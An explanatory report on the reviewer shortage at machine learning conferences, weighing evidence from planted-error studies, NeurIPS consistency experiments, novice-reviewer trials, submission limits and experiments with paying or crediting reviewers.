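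The NeurIPS chairs report that in 2025 they had to recruit more area chairs through self-nomination, so more of them were doing the job for the first time. They write that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people will review and handle papers. The wider range of topics is a separate problem, which adding more of the existing reviewers would not fix. Researchers from fields such as statistical physics and psychology now submit to NeurIPS, and even experienced reviewers may struggle with new subjects because the expert community is still forming.

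Measures against fraud have also made it harder to match papers with experts. Conferences usually let reviewers bid for papers they want to review, which helps organisers find people who know the subject. But groups of authors can abuse bidding to review each other's papers. NeurIPS therefore relied less on bids in 2025 and more on automated matching, which its chairs think introduced other kinds of noise into the reviews.

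Organisers have also introduced penalties to make compulsory reviewers do the work. In 2025, NeurIPS did not let authors see the reviews of their own papers until they had submitted the reviews they owed. It also rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. Under NeurIPS's 2026 rules, area chairs must also finish the summaries they owe before they or their co-authors can see reviews of their own papers. Very poor work could lead to desk rejection or a ban.

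ICML has used penalties on a larger scale. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that it desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 506 reciprocal reviewers had broken its rules on using LLMs. Such penalties may lead more reviewers to submit on time and deter the worst conduct, but they can't make reviewers more knowledgeable about the subject.

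It is hard to tell from these numbers whether decisions got worse. The NeurIPS chairs are optimistic that decisions in 2025 met the standards of previous years, and note that the acceptance rate, 24.5%, was similar to those years. But a conference could accept the same share of papers while choosing them less well. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%, which could reflect weaker submissions, stricter reviewers or more withdrawals.

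The NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores only to end a discussion with authors, then stayed silent or remained critical in private discussion with the area chair. The submission and reviewer counts also don't show whether first-time reviewers catch fewer errors than veterans.

### Limits on submissions

Some organisers have concluded that they cannot end the shortage by recruiting more reviewers, and have begun to restrict the number of papers. ICLR 2027 allows each author at most 20 submissions, including at most one with no qualified reviewer among its authors. The second limit is aimed at people who have never published at a major AI conference. ICLR warns authors who exceed either limit when they submit their abstracts. If they still exceed it at the full-paper deadline, the organisers desk-reject excess papers at random until every author complies.

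ICLR's chairs justify the limits by the field's growth. They argue that newcomers outnumber experts in a fast-growing field, so there may not be enough people able to judge all the work, whereas in a field of constant size the number of qualified reviewers should eventually match the number of papers.

The faster a field grows, the smaller the share of its researchers who have enough experience to review well. Suppose that researchers need four years to become good reviewers and that nobody leaves the field. If the field grows steadily by 18% a year, the average rate for NeurIPS submissions, 52% of its researchers have the necessary experience. At 68% a year, ICLR's latest rate, only 13% do. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than submissions, so these percentages are only illustrative. Unlike a shortage caused by existing researchers writing more papers, a shortage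 caused by an influx of newcomers eases when growth slows, because the newcomers eventually become experts.

The chairs also cite data from ICLR 2026, where about 20% of submissions had no author on the conference's final list of reviewers and organisers. Around 15% of these papers had a single author, and about 40% had authors who submitted several such papers. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of the group. Those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the list.

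These figures suggest that papers without a reviewer among their authors are weaker on average. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, so prejudice against unknown researchers is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, the chairs counted who served, not who was qualified, so an expert whom ICLR excused or never recruited would not be counted. The figures also don't fit easily with ICLR's other counts. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 submissions is 976 papers, but ICLR reported only 779 desk rejections in total. The chairs may have included papers that ICLR removed before counting the 19,525.

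The limits would have done little to reduce the number of papers in 2026. About 3,900 submissions had no reviewer among their authors, and roughly 1,560 of these involved authors with more than one such paper. Removing all 1,560 would have cut submissions by only 8%, after a year in which they rose by 68%, and the new rule would have removed fewer because it lets each author keep one. The 20-paper limit affects fewer than 0.2% of authors. The chairs expect the share of papers without a reviewer to be much higher in 2027, which would make the one-paper limit matter more. They intend the 20-paper limit mainly to deter mass submission and to stop people from evading the one-paper limit by adding a qualified co-author to many papers.

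The chairs admit that the limits have drawbacks. An established researcher from another field may count as a new author because ICLR doesn't recognise the venues where they have published. Junior researchers may have several good papers still unpublished because of poor reviews at earlier conferences. According to the chairs, many of the 2026 papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors were excellent, and ICLR accepted them. The rule also gives senior researchers something to trade, since a paper is exempt from the one-paper limit if a qualified reviewer joins as an author. The chairs are watching for such "gift authorships" and ask people to report them.

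Other organisers are adopting or considering similar measures. AAAI limits each author to ten submissions to AAAI-27 and tells authors to combine closely related ideas into one stronger paper. It still requires all qualified authors to be available to review, though with a light load. After the May cycle, the Association for Computational Linguistics began considering submission limits for the first time. ICLR plans to share data on the results of its policies but has not yet reported how many papers the limits removed, or whether reviewers had more time for the rest.

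## Experiments on reviewers' accuracy, consistency and experience

The counts from conferences don't show whether less experienced people are worse reviewers. Researchers have tested reviewers more directly by planting errors in papers, giving the same papers to two committees, and comparing newcomers with established reviewers.

### Planted errors

In a planted-error study, researchers insert known mistakes into a paper and count how many of those mistakes reviewers report. Schroter and colleagues published a large study of this kind in 2008, using reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal asked 607 reviewers to take part and gave them three published trial reports, with the authors' names removed and nine major errors added. *Keep calm and carry on* adds that the papers contained five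 minor errors as well, and that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.6 to about 3 of the nine major errors (roughly 30%), depending on the paper.

Editors rarely rely on a single report. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, they would find about two-thirds between them. The real figure is probably lower, because several reviewers will report the same easy errors. But a reviewer who has found two or three major errors already has grounds to reject the paper and may stop looking. The number of errors found may therefore understate how often reviewers would keep such a paper out of a journal, though a paper with only one serious error would be harder to stop.

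Reviewers also miss faults that were not planted for an experiment. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

The *BMJ* study predates the recent surge in submissions, and lack of time does not seem to explain its results. In a trial of training at the same journal, untrained reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript and trained reviewers spent 117. Training also made little difference to the quality of their reports. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials, with 616 reviewers at two medical journals, and found no overall effect from training, mentoring or feedback. Results varied a lot between the trials, so some methods may work better than others. But *Problems with Peer Review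 Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that short courses either failed to improve reviews or improved them only temporarily.

### Two committees for the same papers

In a consistency experiment, two independent committees judge the same papers and the organisers compare their decisions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first one at NeurIPS, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

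The program chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment on a larger scale (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each selected paper, then split them at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. The committees did not know that a second copy existed. The table shows their recommendations on the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reports.

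| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee did not | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

Exactly one committee accepted 107 + 96 = 203 of the 882 papers, so the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers and agreed on 77%, the figure that Leike cited. Of the two committees' 206 + 195 = 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were of papers that the other committee did not accept. This percentage is higher than 23.0% because it leaves out the 580 papers that neither committee accepted, which count as agreements in the first calculation. Those 580 include 118 that their authors withdrew.

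If two committees accept an average share *a* of papers and disagree on a share *d* of all papers, the other committee would reject a share *d*/(2*a*) of the accepted ones. Here that is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or 50.6%. The gap between *d* and this share widens as selection gets stricter. For the most prominent presentation slots, the committees chose 29 and 25 papers, with three in common. They disagreed on only about 5% of the 882 papers, but 89% of their choices were papers the other committee had not chosen.

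Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1% of all papers and rejected 77.3% of each other's accepted papers. The real committees were about a third better than chance on both measures.

Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that could have gone the other way, and the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if disagreements with a suitable mark count as agreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed some of the area chairs and senior area chairs what the other committee had written. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their responses, stood by their own decision in 45%, and said the other committee was right in 7%.

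Some disagreements arose because one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for what the organisers considered fatal flaws, although one committee had accepted them.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the 2021 reviews, comparing individual criticisms instead of decisions. It estimates that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that a large number of similar reviewers would eventually raise. Only about a third of reviewers' criticisms also appeared in the other committee's reviews. These figures don't measure how many errors reviewers missed, because many criticisms concern taste or presentation and some are wrong. An LLM checked the concrete criticisms against the papers and classified 18%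 as clearly refuted by the text. But it checked the final versions, so some authors may have already fixed problems that reviewers had correctly pointed out.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014, after correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Scores did not predict later citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores tended to receive fewer citations, which suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. However, citations measure attention, and researchers also cite papers that turn out to be wrong.

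### Consistency as conferences grew

Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, yet Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become more arbitrary. Disagreement was 25.9% in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021. But the 2014 sample was so small that the data are consistent with a true change anywhere from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of four.

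The 2021 figure also depends on whether the withdrawn papers are counted. Huang (2026) calculates in *The Review Lottery* that without them the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, almost the same as in 2014. Some authors also put more effort into answering the reviewers who had given higher scores. In 50 cases they replied only on the copy with the higher average score, which may have made the two committees disagree more.

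Huang also looked for a trend at ICLR, which has not run a comparable experiment but publishes its review scores. Huang used the scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much of the variation came from differences between papers and how much from differences between reviewers. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper and applied a rule fitted to ICLR's actual decisions to determine whether each committee would accept it. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. Disagreement rose by a statistically insignificant 0.25 percentage points a year, while submissions grew about 24-fold.

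The method probably overstates how consistent committees are, because ICLR's public scores are the final ones, given after reviewers have seen each other's reports. When Huang tested it against the NeurIPS 2021 results, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the actual figure was 26.6%. The same test could not have ruled out much noisier reviewers. Huang's results are therefore evidence against a dramatic rise in arbitrariness up to 2025, but a modest rise could have gone undetected.

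Comparing two committees' decisions on the same paper also doesn't show differences between subjects. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared ICLR papers with nearly identical average scores. Among papers scoring about 5 in 2026, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by about six percentage points. Area chairs may have had good reasons for this, such as knowing that reviewers in one field score more harshly. Xu and colleagues found no sign that acceptance rates fell more in the fastest-growing areas, which might have happened if growth simply brought in weaker papers.

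### Newcomers beside regular reviewers

The most detailed comparison of new and established reviewers comes from ICML 2020. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, recruited mainly master's and doctoral students from five leading American universities. They gave each of 187 candidates one of 19 manuscripts to review, and 134 sent in a report. The organisers removed the scores from the reports, judged the text with help from most of the manuscripts' authors, and invited the 52 candidates who had written the best reports to review for ICML. Only 12% of them would have met the conference's usual requirements for volunteer reviewers.

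Each newcomer reviewed three papers, which also had three regular reviewers. A senior researcher was available to answer questions. The organisers sent the newcomers examples and extra reminders, and asked them to correct common faults in their first drafts, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 took about half the work of one area chair. Area chairs, who did not know which reviewers were newcomers, rated the reviews from 1 (failed to meet expectations) to 3 (exceeded expectations).

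| | Newcomers | Invited reviewers | Self-nominated reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality rating, 1 to 3 | 2.26 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| Average length in characters | 4,759 | 2,953 | 2,647 |
| Self-assessed expertise, 1 to 4 | 2.83 | 3.01 | 2.92 |
| Reviews updated after authors replied | 61% | 47% | 34% |

The newcomers' ratings were also higher than the regular pool's overall average of 2.08. Regular reviewers from the same five universities averaged 2.11, so the newcomers' affiliations do not explain their higher ratings.

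This does not mean that students generally review better than professors. The organisers had picked the best 39% of the candidates who completed the test. The newcomers also had fewer papers to review than regular reviewers, who averaged 5.4. The papers they received suited them better, as they had asked to review 99% of them, compared with 88% for the regular pool. They may also have tried harder because they knew they were in an experiment. Area chairs, who had no precise definition of quality to follow, may have favoured long reviews.

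The self-nominated reviewers are more like the people a conference recruits when it needs to grow quickly. Most were early in their careers, though they had published at least two papers at leading venues and had reviewed before. They did not take the test or receive the mentoring. Compared with invited reviewers, they wrote reviews that were rated slightly lower, by 0.09 points, and they gave slightly higher scores, contrary to the common belief that junior reviewers are harsher.

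Stelmakh and colleagues summarise similar comparisons at NeurIPS. In 2016, authors nominated 36% of the reviewers, and 70% of the nominees were doctoral students. The nominees' scores did not differ significantly from those of the reviewers chosen by the organisers, except that they were slightly lower for clarity. That analysis did not cover the text of the reviews. In 2020, area chairs rated reviews from author-nominated reviewers only marginally lower than those from invited reviewers. People reviewing for a major conference for the first time received higher ratings than those who had done it before.

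*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews for one medical specialty journal. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. Reviewers less than ten years past their training did slightly better than those who had trained earlier. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* also cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines over time. However, *Problems with Peer Review* reports that editors gave higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistical or epidemiological analysis.

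More recent studies also find little difference by seniority. *Blended PC Peer Review Model* (2025) describes how MSR, a software engineering conference, added junior reviewers to its committee. Authors rated 43 junior and 65 regular reviews without knowing which were which, and 70% of the ratings for junior reviews were good or better. The sample was small, and authors may have given higher ratings to reviewers who liked their papers. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) covers proposals to use the ALMA radio telescope, which students and new postdoctoral researchers may now review. Their reviews were rated similar in quality to senior researchers' reviews.

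### Separating inexperience from its usual companions

The evidence does not support a general claim that students lower the quality of reviews. New reviewers often differ from established ones in more than experience. Organisers may know less about new reviewers' abilities, give them little guidance or assign them papers outside their subject. The ICML trial showed that inexperienced people can write well-regarded reviews under good conditions. Because it improved selection, guidance, workload and subject match together, it does not show which of these mattered most.

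Selection probably mattered a great deal. The organisers tested candidates on an actual review, while conferences usually judge people by their publications and past service. Guidance alone may achieve less, since training and mentoring had no overall effect in the medical trials. However, those trials mostly aimed to improve reviews in general, and more specific help can work. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained early-career researchers checked published trial reports with an online tool based on the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process had.

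That result is especially useful because it measures detection, whereas most studies of experience rely on someone's opinion of the review. An area chair can see that a report is clear, detailed and polite without knowing that the reviewer overlooked a broken proof, so reviewers who missed the same error might all receive high ratings. However, checking a report against guidelines is easier than judging whether an unusual method is valid, and reviewers who can do the first may not be able to do the second.

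The evidence on subject knowledge has the same problem. At ALMA, reviews by scientists who said they knew little or nothing about a proposal's topic received about the same ratings as reviews by those who worked in the field. Perhaps a good scientist can judge a proposal in a neighbouring field, or perhaps the people rating the reviews could not tell what the reviewer had missed. A planted-error study with reviewers of different seniority and expertise would help settle this.

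### Workload

None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers light or heavy loads. The load per reviewer was also similar in the years of the two consistency experiments. In 2014, 1,474 NeurIPS reviewers submitted around 6,000 scores, or about four each. By 2021 the conference had more than 8,000 reviewers, who probably wrote between four and five reviews each. The comparison therefore tests whether a much larger pool makes more arbitrary decisions, not whether overworked reviewers do. People who review for several conferences may have had a heavier total load in 2021, but neither experiment recorded it.

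Cortes and Lawrence provide some indirect evidence about haste. They found that reviewers who missed the deadline in 2014 wrote shorter reviews and gave higher scores, with less confidence. Late reviewers may differ from punctual ones in other ways, and the experiment was too small to show whether lateness made the committees disagree more.

In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence from the text of reviews at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review. They measured how much each review covered, whether it suggested concrete improvements, and how closely its comments referred to the paper. Neither the median quality of reviews nor the quality of the worst tenth fell consistently. They point out that authors could still see more bad reviews because conferences produce more reviews.

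These measures provide little evidence of whether reviewers noticed errors, and a reviewer who uses an LLM can produce a detailed, well-organised report without reading the paper closely. The data are also selective, because NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review mostly release reviews of accepted papers and the study excluded withdrawn papers. The study's sample ends in 2025, before ACL Rolling Review lowered its threshold for reviewers in May 2026 and before submissions to ICML roughly doubled.

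Another experiment could test whether NeurIPS decisions have become more or less consistent since 2021, but it would add to reviewers' workload. The 2021 experiment duplicated a tenth of the papers, which increased the program committee's work by about 10%. At NeurIPS 2025, with four reviews per paper, the same design would have required roughly 8,600 extra reviews.

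## Trials of paying and rewarding reviewers

Most reviewers work unpaid, so journals might get more or better reviews if they offered money or recognition. Three journals have tested this, and rewards made reviewers faster at all three. The evidence that rewards produce more reviews is weaker.

### Faster reviews

Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor ran a randomised experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, which they describe in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014). They assigned 1,500 referees, as economists call reviewers, to four groups:

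- a control group with six weeks to submit a report
- a group with four weeks
- a group with four weeks and a reward of $100 for meeting the deadline
- a group whose members learned that the journal would publish their turnaround times

The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time by about 12 days and cost the journal nothing. The $100 payment cut it by another eight days. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, also cites this result. Publicity had a smaller effect overall, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash.

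None of the treatments had much effect on how many referees agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. Faster reports help authors but do little for a journal short of reviewers. Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent about two hours on a manuscript, so most of a six-week turnaround is waiting. A reviewer who finishes two weeks earlier may have done the same amount of work.

### More reports from the same invitations

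In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), Cotton and colleagues report a trial of whether money would bring in more reviewer reports at *Critical Care Medicine*, a specialty medical journal. For six months from September 2023, the journal's invitations to review research articles included an offer of $250 in alternating two-week blocks, so the date of the invitation, not a random draw, determined who received the offer. The trial covered 715 invitations for 131 manuscripts.

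Besides paying reviewers, *Biology Open* signed contracts with them in advance and required them to answer an invitation within one working day and submit a report within four. A pilot from July to December 2024 covered 20 manuscripts and had 80 reviewers under contract. According to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), some reviewers received £220 per manuscript, while others received £600 a quarter and had to accept every request, up to three manuscripts. The editor scored each report 0, 50 or 100, and every report scored 100. A reviewer who scored 0 would have received no fee and no further invitations.

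The pilot included all the manuscripts that went to two of the journal's ten academic editors (Gorelick and Clark, 2025, *Fast & Fair peer review*). In spring 2025 the journal made the £220 scheme the default for new submissions. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* summarises a 2026 preprint by Gorelick and Clark on the 2025 papers. The table compares these results with those from *Critical Care Medicine*. For *Biology Open*, the third row is the product of the first two.

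| | *Critical Care Medicine*, no offer | *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | *Biology Open*, unpaid | *Biology Open*, £220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% | 23% | 67% |
| Accepted invitations that led to a report | 88% | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Invitations that led to a report | 42% | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| Speed | 12 days to report (median) | 11 days | 37.7 working days to first decision (mean) | 5.5 working days |

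At *Critical Care Medicine*, the difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The evidence for a difference in completed reports is a little stronger (p = 0.04), and that difference arose partly because people offered payment more often delivered the report they had promised. Editors scored 205 of the 333 reports, and the median was 75 out of 100 with or without payment. *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025) defines a score of 75 as meaning that the comments helped the editor reach a decision.

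The effect at *Biology Open* looks far larger, but the unpaid group is a poor comparison. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that this group included papers for which no contracted reviewer had the right expertise, and papers that sister journals had reviewed, rejected and passed on. Editors might have struggled to find reviewers for many of these papers anyway. The contracted reviewers had also already volunteered to review quickly, so the 67% comes from unusually willing people. According to Journal Metrics (2026), a website for medical authors, the advance commitment explains most of the gap between the two journals. A trial that offered some reviewers the same contract without the fee could test this.

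The journal's median time to a first decision after peer review fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 days in 2025. This comparison covers the whole journal, so it does not depend on which papers went to paid reviewers. But the scheme did not have to supply more reviews, because the number of papers sent for review fell from 208 to 189 even though submissions rose by 15%.

Gorelick, the journal's editor-in-chief, argues that its steady acceptance rate of 33% to 35% shows that review remained rigorous. Editors also gave fewer low scores to paid reports than to unpaid ones. Neither result shows whether paid reviewers caught as many errors as unpaid reviewers, and none of the three journals tested this by planting errors in manuscripts.

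*Biology Open*'s publisher, the Company of Biologists, authorised the scheme for 2026 as well. *Critical Care Medicine* does not seem to have announced a permanent scheme. Cotton and colleagues estimated that paying for every review at the journal would cost nearly $150,000 a year.

### The cost of an additional report

Suppose a publisher handles 20,000 papers and needs three reviews of each. At $250 a review, it would pay $15 million, or $750 per paper, much of it to people who would have reviewed for nothing. If the publisher got the same response as *Critical Care Medicine*, it would need about 120,600 invitations to get 60,000 paid reports. The same invitations without an offer of payment would have produced about 50,900 reports.

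| | Reports | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| Would have arrived without payment | 50,900 | $12.7 million |
| Additional | 9,100 | $2.3 million |
| Total | 60,000 | $15.0 million |

The publisher has to pay the whole $15 million to get the 9,100 additional reports, because it can't tell in advance who would have worked unpaid. Each additional report therefore costs far more than the fee:

$250 × 0.498 ÷ (0.498 − 0.422) ≈ $1,640

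This estimate is very uncertain, since the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from about $950 to more than $40,000 per additional report. *Biology Open*'s figures would give only about £320, but this assumes its unpaid papers are a fair comparison and excludes the cost of running the pool.

The publisher could instead obtain 60,000 unpaid reports by sending about 21,600 more invitations, if enough suitable people were left to ask. Paying reviewers would avoid those extra invitations, at a cost of nearly $700 per invitation. Payment makes more sense when a journal has run out of people to invite or needs a report urgently, and Cotton and colleagues suggest using it in public health emergencies. At a conference that requires authors to review, most reports would arrive anyway, so better reviews would have to be the main justification for a fee.

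### Credits that reviewers can spend

Reviewers could also earn credits towards the handling of their own papers. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, proposes a currency called OpenReview Points, named after the website on which many machine learning conferences manage their reviews. Several conferences would ideally share it. Zhong gives these values only as illustrations:

| Ways to earn points | Points | Ways to spend points | Points |
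|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a standard review | 1 | Opt out of an assigned review duty | 5 |
| Complete an emergency review | 2 | Exempt a co-author from compulsory reviewing | 10 |
| Win recognition as an outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Request another expert reviewer for a disputed paper | 50 |
| Serve as that additional expert | 50 | Register for a conference free of charge | 100 |

Authors might also have to deposit ten points with each paper, which they would get back if the conference accepted the paper or considered it a fair attempt. At these values, an author who lost a deposit would need to write ten standard reviews to replace it. The deposit could reduce the number of papers, whereas most of the other rules only affect who reviews them. Zhong argues that conferences could identify hopeless papers reliably enough, since the NeurIPS committees agreed most often on clear rejections.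 Zhong would give newcomers a starting balance and refund some of their early submissions in full.

Letting researchers exchange points for an exemption from reviewing could make the shortage worse. Zhong replies that people who would give up many points to avoid reviewing probably write poor reviews when forced to. Conferences could use the points they collect to attract people who have more time, including researchers who are not submitting a paper and so are not required to review. The effect on the shortage depends on how many points reviews earn and exemptions require. In Zhong's example, one emergency review by someone recognised as outstanding earns five points, enough to opt out of a later reviewing duty.

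Researchers might also earn points by writing many careless reviews. Zhong would limit the number of reviews that earn points and let a paper's other reviewers and its area chair vote to deduct points for bad reviews. Reviewers could misuse those votes against rivals, so Zhong suggests requiring near-unanimity and allowing appeals. Zhong would also ban selling or transferring points, to stop wealthy groups from buying privileges, and make points expire so that they don't lose value as more accumulate.

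Zhong has no experimental results and suggests that conferences start with rewards they already offer. ICML, for example, gave free registration to the top 25% of its reviewers in 2026. Conferences could allocate these rewards by points and compare the results with earlier years, although rapid growth would make the comparison hard to interpret.

### Objections to payment

Payment could make reviewers less willing to work unpaid if they came to regard reviewing as a job. Chetty and colleagues looked for this effect and found that, after payments ended, referees who had received cash were no slower than those who had worked to the same four-week deadline without it. This is reassuring about small, temporary rewards, but it does not show how researchers would respond to unpaid requests once they were used to payment from several journals.

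Reviewers might also rush to earn more. Academica's *Compensating peer reviewers may speed up publishing process*, summarising an article in *Nature*, reports a concern that they would put quantity before quality. Downes (2026), who writes a blog on learning, has "no doubt" that quality would decline as people got used to being paid, though he gives no data. *Biology Open* tries to prevent this by paying only for reports that an editor considers good enough. That should deter obviously careless work, but the results so far cover too little time to rule out the gradual decline that Downes expects.

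Cost is a more immediate problem for poorer journals. *Biology Open*'s 20-paper pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000, of which only £16,820 went to reviewers. The blog NeuroDojo (2025) quotes a pseudonymous editor who put the other costs at £2,200 per paper, close to what many mid-range journals charge authors to publish. But EASE points out that some of these costs, which included legal fees and software development, would not recur. NeuroDojo replies that the editor's objection holds only if publishers either make no profit or must keep all of it. That reply works for profitable publishers but not for a small society journal with no surplus. Credits would avoid the problem because researchers would earn them by working.

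### Gains for one journal and for all journals

If only richer journals paid, they might gain reviews that poorer journals would otherwise have received. Suppose that 100 researchers each have time for six reviews a year, or 600 in total. One journal starts paying, and the reviews they write for it rise from 50 to 80 a year. If they make time by declining 30 requests from other journals, the paying journal gets 60% more reviews, but the total is still 600.

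The results from *Critical Care Medicine* and *Biology Open* cannot rule this out, because they cover only each journal's own invitations. Chetty and colleagues found little or no effect on how quickly the same referees reviewed for other journals. But earning a single $100 reward takes up little of a referee's year, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if many journals paid regularly. Journals may also have to compete with other buyers of reviewers' time, such as AI developers who hire specialists. LaLIST's *Rémunéré à l’examen par les pairs* (2026) reports on companies that already pay researchers to review manuscripts for journals.

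The company that runs a submission system such as ScholarOne could test whether payment increases the total number of reviews by offering randomly chosen researchers a fee for every review they write for any journal on the system. If they wrote more reviews over a year than researchers without the offer, and did not review less elsewhere, payment would have increased the total. The effect might be much smaller than *Biology Open*'s results suggest. If every journal paid £220, researchers would no longer have a financial reason to choose *Biology Open* over the others, and the total would rise only if they spent less time on research, teaching or leisure.

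## How reviewers save time and how authors adapt

Reviewers, paid or unpaid, lack the time to check everything in a paper, so they rely partly on features that are quicker to judge, such as the quality of the writing or whether the results beat earlier ones. These shortcuts become less reliable once authors can produce the same features without doing sound research.

### Stock objections

*What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (Rogers and Augenstein, 2020) lists objections that reviewers in natural language processing (NLP) use to dismiss papers quickly. Reviewers complain that a method doesn't beat the best published result, that it is too simple, that the topic is narrow, that the experiments use a language other than English, or that the paper is written in poor English. Some papers deserve these criticisms, but a reviewer can make them without working out whether a paper's claims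 are true.

Rogers and Augenstein suspect that reviewers replace the hard question of how good a paper is with an easier one, such as whether there is an obvious way to improve it. They think this explains why EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, accepted 24.6% of long papers in 2020 but only 16.7% of short ones, which have room for fewer experiments. Short papers may also have been weaker on average.

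Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, looked for such objections in 684 reviews from ACL Rolling Review. They used GPT-4 to pick out 1,776 suspect passages. Three people checked a sample of 100 and judged about 74% to be true candidates. If that holds for the rest, the average review contained almost two candidates. Experienced reviewers then classified 500 of the passages. The most common objection was a demand for extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about novelty and language.

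The people who classified the passages often disagreed about which objection a passage contained. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 with the original guidelines and 0.52 with fuller definitions and examples. A conference that punished lazy objections would probably face similar disputes. Authors also see lazy objections more readily than reviewers do. These objections made up 24.3% of the reviewing problems that authors reported at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), but authors have an obvious reason to consider a criticism lazy.

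Overload only partly explains why reviewers use stock objections. Rogers and Augenstein mainly blame conferences for asking reviewers to rank papers that have little in common and are often outside their specialism. Reviewers with more time would still face that problem. Nobody has tested whether the same reviewers use more stock objections when they have more papers to review.

### Citations, arguments and length

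Reviewers also seem to favour papers that cite their work. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) compared the scores that cited and uncited reviewers gave the same papers, so differences in quality between papers could not affect the result. It also controlled for reviewers' expertise, seniority and how much they had wanted to review the paper.

At EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation, reviewers whose work a paper cited scored it 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale than other reviewers did. At ICML 2020, which used a six-point scale, the difference was 0.16 points across 1,031 papers and 0.42 points in a stricter comparison of 60 papers. An extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so a gain of 0.23 points is worth roughly 2.5%, which matters only for borderline papers. Cited reviewers may also be more lenient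 for some reason the data did not capture.

A reviewer can also save effort by giving in to the authors. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised scores only to end a discussion. The chairs suggest that authors now argue so much that they wear reviewers out. They give no count, so this may be rare. Where it happens, persistence helps authors even if the reviewer remains unconvinced, unless the area chair notices that the reviewer's private comments don't match the score.

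The people who assess reviews take shortcuts too. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 458 reviewers and area chairs from NeurIPS 2022. The researchers padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding substance, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. Each participant rated either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Ratings for how fully the review covered the paper rose most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

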